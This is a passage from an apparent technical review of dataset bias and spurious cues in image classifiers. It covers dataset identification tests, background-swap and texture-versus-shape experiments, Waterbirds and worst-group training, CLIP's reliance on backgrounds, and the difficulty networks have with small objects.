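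Saleknia and Sabokrou used a model to increase the resolution of DataComp's images without changing what the images showed, then tried to tell the new versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, exactly chance, but a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 features scored 76.6%. They count this in favour of clustering, because it did not detect a difference unrelated to content. However, the result also shows that clustering can miss a difference that a simple classifier can find, so it could also miss a small but real difference in content.

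On the three datasets themselves, a linear classifier using the DINOv2 numbers reached 67%, compared with 47% for clustering. Some of the 20-point gap may come from traces of image size, since the resolution experiment shows that the DINOv2 numbers retain them. So the 67% may overstate how much the datasets differ in content, and the 47% probably understates it.

The captions from Zeng and colleagues are better evidence because they contain no pixels, so they can't carry traces of resizing directly. Classifiers trained on them still reached 64% to 66% accuracy. A small, blurred image might lead the captioning model to write a vaguer caption, but this seems unlikely to explain an accuracy twice that of guessing. The lists of objects also contain no pixels, though classifiers reached only about 52% with them. The result for average colour should also hold, since resizing hardly changes an image's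 average colour.

The results for outlines are less secure. Zeng and colleagues drew the outlines before the final resizing. When images are resized to 224 pixels, a one-pixel line in a 100-pixel image becomes about two pixels thick, while the same line in a 500-pixel image becomes thinner than a pixel and fades. The classifiers could therefore have learned the original image size from line thickness. The same problem may affect the labelled boxes and, to a lesser extent, the maps of objects and distances. Zeng and colleagues concluded from the higher accuracy on outlines and distances that shape and layout differ significantly between the datasets. This may be true, but the comparison with captions doesn't establish it.

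The datasets therefore do differ in content, and by more than clustering suggests, but file size probably also contributes to the 82% to 85% accuracy on whole images. These experiments don't show how much. A more direct test would be to retrain the network on images selected so that all three datasets have the same mix of original sizes.

### Chest X-rays

Telling datasets apart might be harder with chest X-rays, because every image shows the same part of the body in shades of grey. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran the test on four large public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one, PadChest, from Spain. They took 100,000 frontal images from each, gave them all the same file format, compression and size, and made sure no patient had images in both the training and test sets. They also cropped the images to the lungs and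 covered the top corners, where hospitals often place markers.

They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many of a dataset's images the network finds with how often it is right when it names that dataset. A convolutional network scored 99.3 on the cropped images, 99.0 on the heart and lung tissue alone, 86.6 on maps of the organs, and 88.6 on the organs' outlines. Differences in framing may partly explain the last two scores. On average, the background covers 40% of the image in CheXpert, one of the American collections, and 30% in PadChest.

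Dack and Dai attribute most of the effect to brightness and texture. When they cut the cropped images into patches and shuffled them, the network still scored 97.8, so it hardly needed the arrangement of the organs. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys texture, the score fell to 62.5, still well above the 25 or so expected from guessing. They had already adjusted every image to the same average brightness and contrast, so the network must have used some other difference in how often each shade of grey occurred.

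The resolution objection applies here too. PadChest's images were originally smaller than the others, and making all the files the same size doesn't remove traces of earlier resizing. But the network still scored 93.7 when the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so such fine traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### From a difference to a harm

For two datasets, a little algebra shows what an accuracy figure implies. Suppose a classifier answers "dataset A" for a share x of the images in A and a share y of those in B. If the test uses equal numbers from both, its accuracy is (x + 1 − y) / 2, so

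x − y = 2 × accuracy − 1

Liu and He trained a network to tell ImageNet's test images from those of ImageNet-v2, the copy by Recht and colleagues. It scored 81.8%, so x − y is about 0.64, which means that some property the network can detect is about 64 percentage points more common in one set than in the other. The calculation doesn't identify the property or show whether it affects object recognition. Classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of only about 12 points from the first set to the second.

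The test also can't detect a bias that all the datasets share. If skis appear with people equally often in every collection, the presence of a person doesn't help to identify the collection, even if it misleads a ski classifier. Liu and He call their pseudo-datasets truly unbiased, but this only means that they don't differ from one another. They all come from YFCC and share whatever is unusual about it.

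A difference between datasets can lead to a shortcut when it helps predict the labels. If YFCC's images were darker than others to the same degree whatever they showed, darkness wouldn't help a network trained on YFCC tell a dog from a car, though the network might still do badly on bright images because it had seen few of them. The risk arises when someone combines datasets with different proportions of each label. If most of the pneumonia cases in a combined collection of X-rays came from one hospital, the typical brightness and texture of that hospital's images would predict pneumonia. Dack and Dai didn't test whether this happens in diagnosis.

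Torralba and Efros measured harm in a separate experiment. They trained classifiers on one dataset to find images containing cars, then tested them on others. They used average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above those without. On ImageNet's test images, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while classifiers trained on the other five datasets averaged 29.4. All of these classifiers were tested on the same images, so the images' difficulty can't explain the gap.

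Even this result doesn't show why the score was lower, because the datasets differed in camera angles, kinds of car, and which images stood for "not a car". Any of these could be the cause. To find out whether a particular cue is responsible, researchers have to change only that cue in the image.

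## Experiments that set the background or texture against the object

To change only the background, researchers cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into another. If the new background suggests a different label from the object, the result is a conflict image, and the network's answer shows which of the two influenced it more. But pasting also leaves unnatural edges and lighting, which may make the network fail. Careful researchers therefore also paste objects onto backgrounds that suit them, so that the edges are just as unnatural but the object and background suggest the same label.

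### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on ImageNet. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, so random guessing is right 11% of the time. The table gives their results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on its photographs of the nine classes.

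| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points when the backgrounds are random. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 14 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class, so only the other 6 measure the effect of the background's class. For the network trained on nine classes, that effect is 14 points. Across all the networks tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ImageNet's finer categories or its larger number of photographs explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

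A search for the most misleading backgrounds found, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one that made the network predict the background's class. A background chosen at random misleads the network far less often.

To test whether the training photographs cause the reliance on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images of objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than the network trained on the original photographs, and only 15% accurate on backgrounds alone. It did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs, where the background helps identify the object. Breaking the link between background and label in the training images therefore removed most of the reliance, with no change to the network's design.

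A random background may be nearly right or completely wrong for an object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured what happens in between. They took 1,137 ImageNet photographs, removed the object from each, filled the gap with software, and pasted in other objects. To measure how far an object was from the background's original category, they used the last layers of ten trained classifiers. Each category has its own list of weights there, and the distance between categories i and j is

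distance(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the two lists. They averaged this distance over the ten classifiers after putting it on a common scale.

In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the farthest. Measuring distance with WordNet or CLIP's representation of the category names instead gave differently shaped curves, so the decline seems to follow visual similarity as classifiers learn it. However, accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings.

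### One object's texture on another's shape

A cue that competes with an object's shape can also lie on the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface pattern of another. One of their images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and showed them to people for 300 milliseconds each. People and networks had to choose one of the 16 categories, and the researchers calculated

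shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either cue, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other convolutional networks, the share ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning the shapes of whole objects, which may help explain why networks trained on it rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The right label was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

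They then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The 9 by 9 network scored only 10.0% on this version. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%, so the same design can learn to favour shape when the images require it.

### The re-test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to these pictures:

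- The texture often includes pieces of shape. The "bottle" texture, for example, consists of many small bottles.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their own experiment removed one cue at a time, while the remaining cues still indicated the same object. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They also removed colour. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

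| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

With 224-pixel images, the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the first column and 37 in the second. The basic ResNet-50 does well with the larger squares and badly with the smaller ones. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, meaning parts of objects, and that the earlier experiment's results may reflect this rather than a preference for texture.

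However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, as they acknowledge. They report similar patterns with other ways of suppressing each cue, which makes it less likely that one particular filter explains the result.

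The two experiments also measure different things, so both results could be right. Conflict images test which cue has more weight when texture and shape disagree, while removing a cue tests whether the network can do without it. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for matching the texture and 2 for matching the shape, then chooses the category with the highest total. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always chooses the category that matches the texture. If the researchers remove the texture from an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so accuracy doesn't fall.

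Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 in the same way on satellite and medical images, and the results fit the view that the collection matters. The model depended more on texture when trained on satellite images, and strongly on colour when trained on most of the medical collections.

### Waterbirds

For the experiments so far, researchers mostly took networks trained on existing photographs and altered the test images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the shortcut into the training set, so that they knew its strength exactly. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has four groups:

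| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, the same share as in the example of cows and camels. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so there are enough images where the bird and background don't match to measure each group separately.

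Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fine-tune an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The average stayed high because it weights each group by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those images, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by only half a point.

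The network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It could do this by memorising the exceptions, which doesn't help with new waterbirds in forests.

### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

where each L is the average loss within one group. In practice, their algorithm gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and makes larger corrections for images in those groups.

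This isn't enough for a network that can memorise its training images. Once it has memorised them, all four losses are close to zero, and so is their maximum. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large network weights, which makes memorising harder.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
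| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst group, strong penalty, extra weight for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty makes ordinary training worse. A network that can't memorise the exceptions will make some errors, and average accuracy falls least when those errors are in a rare group. With worst-group training, the same penalty pushes the network towards a rule that works for all four groups.

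The method in the last row adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group, because accuracy on small groups drops more between training and testing. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

A simpler remedy is to sample the four groups equally often during training. With the best settings Sagawa and colleagues found for each method, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for worst-group training and 63.7% for ordinary training.

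These methods require someone to identify the shortcut and label every training image with its group, though the labels don't have to be fully accurate. On the CelebA portraits, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for ordinary training.

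### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether retraining only the last layer of a network would improve its accuracy on its worst group. Their Waterbirds network had done far better on that group when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so they froze the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

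The frozen layers produce the same numbers for each image before and after this change, and the new layer only combines them differently. Those numbers must therefore already have contained the information needed to recognise the bird. In the terms used earlier, the bird was represented but unused or underused.

Another of their findings shows how this can happen. The network's scores for a whole picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a gull adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird" even though it scores the gull correctly. If a new last layer reduces the forest's effect to −1, the total becomes +1 and the answer is right.

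The network can represent the bird even when training includes no conflict images. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% on grey backgrounds. As noted earlier, though, the network may have learned about birds from ImageNet, and a network can fail to learn a difficult cue when a simple one predicts every label.

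For texture, retraining the last layer recovers much less. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the painting-style images, which raised its shape share from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Either the frozen layers held too little information about shape, or the last layer couldn't extract it with a weighted sum.

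Bersch and colleagues looked for a similar distinction inside a vision transformer by applying its final classifier to each patch separately, to see which category the patch supported. In some images that the network misclassified, many patches still supported the correct object. Using the patches to re-rank the network's top guesses raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed, though it may help less on new ones.

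In most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, however, few patches supported the object. This is a reason not to assume that the Waterbirds result holds for every network and object, although it doesn't prove that the information was missing, because a newly trained classifier might find evidence that the original one can't. A bird also usually takes up more of the picture than a stethoscope does, and a network may represent an object less well when it fills few pixels.

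### CLIP and other vision-language models

In Bersch and colleagues' experiment, CLIP's accuracy declined with distance like that of the other models, although learning from images with their accompanying text might be expected to make it less dependent on the background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi examined CLIP and related models in more detail in *Concept Regions Matter*. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, but it hardly changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others.

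Part of the drop may come from the editing itself, because no edited version with a suitable background was included for comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also caution against blaming the background for every error. To find the cause of each error, they made a heatmap of how much each region of the image was estimated to influence the answer. They did this by grouping similar patches, blocking one group at a time, and measuring how much the match between image and text weakened. They attributed an error to the background if the high-scoring regions were mainly there.

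By this measure, the background accounted for 15.6% of the CLIP model's errors in the new settings, while confusion between similar categories, such as two kinds of ape, accounted for 43.7%. The same pattern held in CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark that divides animal photographs into those with easy backgrounds and those with hard ones. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 2.0% of images in the easy set to 3.4% in the hard set. This increase accounts for about a tenth of the difference in error rate between the two sets.

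The heatmaps may understate the background's influence. If two species are almost equally likely based on an ape's face, an unusual background could change the model's answer even though the heatmap still lies mainly on the face. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as confusion between similar categories. Removing the background and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

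Larger models were more accurate but didn't clearly rely less on the background. Among three models of increasing size trained on the same two billion LAION images, the background accounted for 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% of errors. Shrinking the object raised the background's share of errors far more than any other change Agarwal and colleagues tried. They say that dividing the image into smaller patches consistently reduces background reliance, but in their results, smaller patches lowered the share from 23.6% to 14.2% for one pair of models and raised it from 14.0% to 15.6% for another.

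The background's influence is harder to measure in vision-language models that write out their answers. Waterbirds shows what a network learns from a deliberately skewed training set, but these models learn from much more varied images, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested them on realistic questions instead. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing evaluations often count how many absent objects a model reports without separating answers based on the object from answers prompted by the background.

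### Whether using the background is a mistake

The background is arguably legitimate evidence. A blurred shape on the sea is probably a waterbird, and Xiao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also use context to recognise objects. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object, six networks still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories.

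Bayes' rule shows how much weight the background deserves. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, that 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds appear in forests, and that the bird's appearance doesn't otherwise depend on the background. For a bird in a forest,

odds of a waterbird = odds from the bird alone × 1/19

If the bird alone makes "waterbird" 99% likely, the conflicting background lowers the odds to 99/19, which is still a probability of 84%. If the bird alone makes it 90% likely, the probability falls to 32%. Even an ideal classifier calibrated to these proportions would therefore get conflict images wrong when the bird is hard to make out, so an error on a conflict image doesn't always mean that the classifier used the evidence badly.

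But the calculation is only right when the proportions match those in the training images. In the Waterbirds test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the factor of 1/19 should be 1, and a classifier that still applies 1/19 will misclassify birds it could otherwise recognise. The results on grey backgrounds show that classifiers do make these errors.

Using the background helps when birds and backgrounds are paired in the same proportions as in training. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, and worst-group training also lowered it by a few points. Someone sorting more photographs from the same source might reasonably prefer the original network, but it would be a poor choice for a survey of waterbirds that nest in forests.

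## Experiments on objects that fill few pixels

The birds, cats and vehicles in these experiments mostly filled a large part of the picture, but a stethoscope in a photograph of a hospital ward may fill less than a thousandth of it. Part of the difficulty with such details comes from their small size, regardless of what the training images contain.

### What resizing and averaging leave

A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels might contain an object 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Resizing the photograph to 224 by 224 multiplies widths by 224/4,000 and heights by 224/3,000, so the object becomes roughly 6 pixels wide and 7 high. About 42 pixels, or 0.08% of the image, replace the original 10,000. In a vision transformer that divides the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, they would fill about a sixth of one patch.

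A convolutional network then averages its final 7 by 7 feature map. Suppose one number in each cell measures the evidence for a stethoscope, and it is 10 in the cell with the stethoscope and 0 in the other 48. Its average is 10/49, or 0.20. Suppose another number measures the evidence for a hospital corridor, and it is 0 in the stethoscope's cell and 0.5 in each of the other 48. Its average is 24/49, or 0.49. The stethoscope signal is therefore less than half as strong as the corridor signal when it reaches the last layer, although it was much stronger in its own cell.

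The last layer can compensate with a large weight for the stethoscope, but this also amplifies noise. If the noise is independent between cells, averaging divides the signal by 49 but the noise only by √49, or 7. The signal-to-noise ratio is then one seventh of what it was in the stethoscope's own cell. Noise in neighbouring cells is usually similar, so the loss may be larger.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, give the general rule. If a change to an object affects M of the N patches or cells, then

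change in the average ≈ (M/N) × average change in the affected patches

A higher input resolution preserves more detail but doesn't change this fraction. At 384 by 384 pixels, the object in the example would be about 10 by 13 pixels but still cover 0.08% of the image.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether small details survive until the averaging by freezing SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP, and training small classifiers on its output. Their test pictures showed a target 14 pixels wide among 10 to 50 other objects on a white 384-by-384-pixel background. The classifiers had to identify the target's colour and shape from six possible answers. When the target was alone, every version was at least 99.6% accurate.

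Each cluttered picture had a second version in which the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. A classifier succeeded only if it got both versions right, which guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time. A classifier that received the average of all 729 patches scored 3.5%. One that had learned to concentrate the weights on the target, and so received a weighted average, scored 93.5%. The patches therefore still contained the detail, but plain averaging hid it.

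The swap makes this a hard test because it leaves the overall numbers of colours and shapes unchanged, so a classifier that only counts them across the whole picture can't pass. In a version without colours or swaps, where the target was 7 pixels wide, the plain average did better, scoring 58.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The weighted average still scored 93.7%.

Results on photographs were much weaker. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal, and required both answers to be right. The plain average scored 4.3%, a weighted average guided by the question 17.0%, and an average over the correct region 33.0%. They attribute the low top score largely to noisy labels and ambiguous colours. The task tests whether a classifier can pick out one object among several, so it is less useful for judging the effect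 of object size.

### Shrinking and moving ImageNet's objects

Networks trained on ImageNet get little practice with small objects. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured this using the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. A category's size score is the average of

(box height × box width) ÷ (image height × image width)

A category's centre score is the average of 1 − d, where d is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets between the centre of the image and the centre of the box. Most categories have high centre scores, and the average box covers about half the image. "Toyshop" has the highest size and centre scores, "balance beam" has the lowest size score, and "volleyball" has the lowest centre score. However, boxes overstate the area of thin objects. For example, a box around a ski lying diagonally contains mostly snow.

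Fatima and colleagues then removed the objects from ImageNet's validation images, used software to fill the gaps, and tested the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base on the edited images. The network tended to recognise more of these images in categories with small or off-centre objects. The correlation was weak, which they expected because categories also differ in how hard they are to recognise from the object itself.

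The Hard-Spurious-ImageNet test set controls object size directly. Each image contains an object cut out along its bounding box, resized to a square with sides of 56, 84 or 112 pixels, and pasted onto a 224 by 224 pixel background. The object is in the centre or the top right corner, and the background is either the object's original one, with the gap filled, or a random one. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet images.

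| Object's share of the area | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

For a centred object, a random background lowers accuracy by 19 points at the largest size and 30 at the smallest. But accuracy also falls from 76% to 39% when the object is small but keeps its own background, so a misleading background can't explain that drop. The likely causes are the loss of detail, the smaller area and the pasting.

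Moving the object to the corner lowers performance by at most 6 points, while shrinking it from 25% to 6% of the area lowers it by 27 to 40. The network's design probably explains much of this difference. ResNet-50 applies the same filters everywhere, and its final averaging discards position, so an object in the corner contributes about as much as one in the centre. A smaller object covers about 3 of the final map's 49 cells instead of 12. The filters also respond to it differently, because their size in pixels is fixed.

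Position matters more for some other networks. The score of MViTv2, a transformer, fell from 29.5% to 14.2% when medium-sized objects on random backgrounds moved from the centre to the corner. The test may understate the effect of position in practice, because Fatima and colleagues left out the usual central crop, which could cut off part of an object in the corner.

Hiera, another transformer, scores 84.5% on ordinary images but scored only 1.3% on the smallest objects placed in the corner of random backgrounds. ConvNeXt-Base scored highest of the five networks, at 15.0%. Fatima and colleagues also made a harder version of the test using backgrounds from categories that ConvNeXt-Base could often identify without the object. With the smallest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 1.0% and the other four scored zero.

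### Why augmentation hurt in the corner

Augmentation means altering training images at random to add variety. Fatima and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 in the table with one trained using a modern augmentation recipe. The second network did better on ordinary images (80.3%) and on most of the altered test images. But when the object was in the corner of a random background, it did worse at every size, scoring 4.5% instead of 7.0%, 20.0% instead of 27.4%, and 36.4% instead of 46.6%.

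Standard augmentation may strengthen shortcuts because it takes no account of them. Two parts of the training recipe make this plausible. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and divides the label between the two in proportion to their areas. A rectangle that covers 6% of the picture therefore gets only 6% of the label, so the network learns to favour the category of the surrounding photograph, which the test counts as wrong. Random erasing blanks out part of a photograph but keeps its label, which rewards the network for using whatever is left, including the background.

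This doesn't explain why objects in the centre were mostly unaffected. One possibility is that a network trained on ImageNet has learned a bias towards objects there. This is a guess, because nobody tested the parts of the recipe separately.

### What the remedies gained

Fatima and colleagues also tried to repair a ResNet-50 by training it further on images of this kind. They called images "easy" if the object had one of the two larger sizes and its own background, and "hard" if it had one of the two smaller sizes and a random background. The rest were "medium". They made 320 of the 400 training images per category easy to imitate ImageNet's shortage of small objects.

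The experiments compared ordinary further training with two remedies. The first was last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues had used on Waterbirds. The second, Just Train Twice, trains a network, finds the images it gets wrong, and trains again with extra copies of those images. The experiments also included ordinary training with equal numbers of images for all 12 combinations of size, position and background.

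| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Last layer retrained | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary, equal numbers | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Ordinary training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Balancing the images worked best. Retraining the last layer added 2 points on hard images but lost about as many on easy ones, and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on all three.

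The balanced training also helps to separate the effects of background and size. Before it, random backgrounds lowered this network's accuracy on the smallest centred objects by 34 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by only 8, but the network still recognised just 54.6% of those objects on random backgrounds, compared with 75.3% of the largest ones. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore comes from the object's size rather than the background.

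These gains may not carry over to real photographs. Every object in the set sits in a pasted square with visible edges, so a network could learn to find the square and classify what is inside it. That would not help it find a stethoscope hanging from someone's neck, which has no square border.

### What the pasted squares can't separate

A second problem is that the squares include some of the object's original surroundings. Fatima and colleagues repeated the test with objects cut out along their outlines. ResNet-50's accuracy on the largest centred objects fell from 72% to 55% on their own backgrounds and from 56% to 31% on random ones. The researchers attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, especially for small, thin objects such as insects. But the larger drop on random backgrounds could also be because the surroundings in the squares had helped the model identify the objects.

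The filled-in backgrounds aren't entirely neutral either, because a few may still contain an object from the original category. The software left an object in place if annotators had not drawn a box around it.

Shrinking an object removes detail as well as area, which is the hardest problem to avoid. An insect shrunk to 56 pixels wide may lose the markings that identify it, and no network could recover them. One way to measure this effect would be to shrink each object to 56 pixels, enlarge it to 112, and paste it at that size. If accuracy stayed near that for the small objects, lost detail would be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, but if it rose nearly to that for the large objects, the main cause would be the reduced area.

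### Hard ImageNet

Real photographs avoid these artefacts, but they also differ from one another in ways nobody controls. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) studied 15 ImageNet categories: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. In earlier research, people had inspected the five internal features that contributed most to a network's score for each ImageNet category. For these 15, all five responded to something other than the object.

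Workers traced the objects in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. Moayeri and colleagues used the outlines to remove each object by turning its pixels grey, turning its whole bounding box grey to hide its shape as well, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the same picture. They trained a new last layer to tell the 15 categories apart for both a ResNet-50 and DeiT, a vision transformer of about the same size, and then tested the two models.

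| Network | Object present | Object grey | Box grey | Box covered with scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The scores are high partly because the list of labels is short, since an ice rink full of players has only one plausible label among these 15. But DeiT with its original last layer, which chooses among 1,000 categories, still gave the missing object's label more than half the time under every kind of removal. This was several times the rate for a comparison set of 20 more typical categories.

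A correct answer without the object shows that the background is sufficient, but the network might still use the object when it is there. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also compared the effects of adding equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background. In many of these tests, noise in the background reduced accuracy more, which suggests that the networks depended more on it even when the object was visible.

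The objects in these categories were smaller and less central than those in the comparison set. In some images, the usual resizing and central crop removed the object completely, leaving only background in the network's input. In the comparison set, the crop never removed more than a quarter of an object.

But size can't be the only reason, because howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that dense foliage and baseball fields are very easy to recognise. A space bar combines both difficulties, because it is a plain strip beside dozens of detailed keys that cover more of the picture. The 15 categories were chosen for their strong shortcuts, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in ImageNet as a whole.

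Moayeri and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the last layer. One added noise to the backgrounds during training and penalised sensitivity to background pixels. The other used equal numbers of images with strong and weak shortcuts. The improvement was modest, although they describe it as considerable. With both remedies together, ResNet-50's accuracy on images with the box covered, where lower is better, fell from 67.4% to 63.9%. Its accuracy on intact images also fell, from 94.3% to 91.3%, so most of the first drop could be a general loss of accuracy.

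### CLIP's preference for larger objects

The captions that CLIP learns from can mention several objects, so it might represent small objects better than a network that learns a single label per photograph. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, using computer-generated scenes of two to five objects, one of them larger than the rest. They varied the position of the large object so that position couldn't explain the result.

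One experiment compared CLIP's list of numbers for each scene with its lists for pictures of single objects, and recorded which object was most similar. The scenes had four objects, one of them large. When OpenAI's CLIP matched a scene to one of its four objects, it chose the large one 65% of the time. Versions trained on LAION and DataComp did so 85% of the time, and SigLIP 78%. Without a preference, the share would be 25%. The preference was weaker in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, where the largest object accounted for 37% to 44% of the matches across the models tested.

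Similarity to one object doesn't show that information about the others is missing, so Abbasi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same lists of numbers. In scenes with two objects, the classifiers identified the larger one almost perfectly, but the smaller one only 26% to 42% of the time. With 72 possible objects, that is still well above chance, so the lists kept some information about the smaller object, but much less of it was easy to extract.

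Abbasi and colleagues propose that larger objects have more influence because they cover more patches. They report that the token CLIP uses to summarise an image gives the large object a larger total attention weight. This is consistent with simple averaging over patches, but it is weak evidence that CLIP prefers large objects, because an object with four times the area would receive four times the total weight even if every patch had the same weight.

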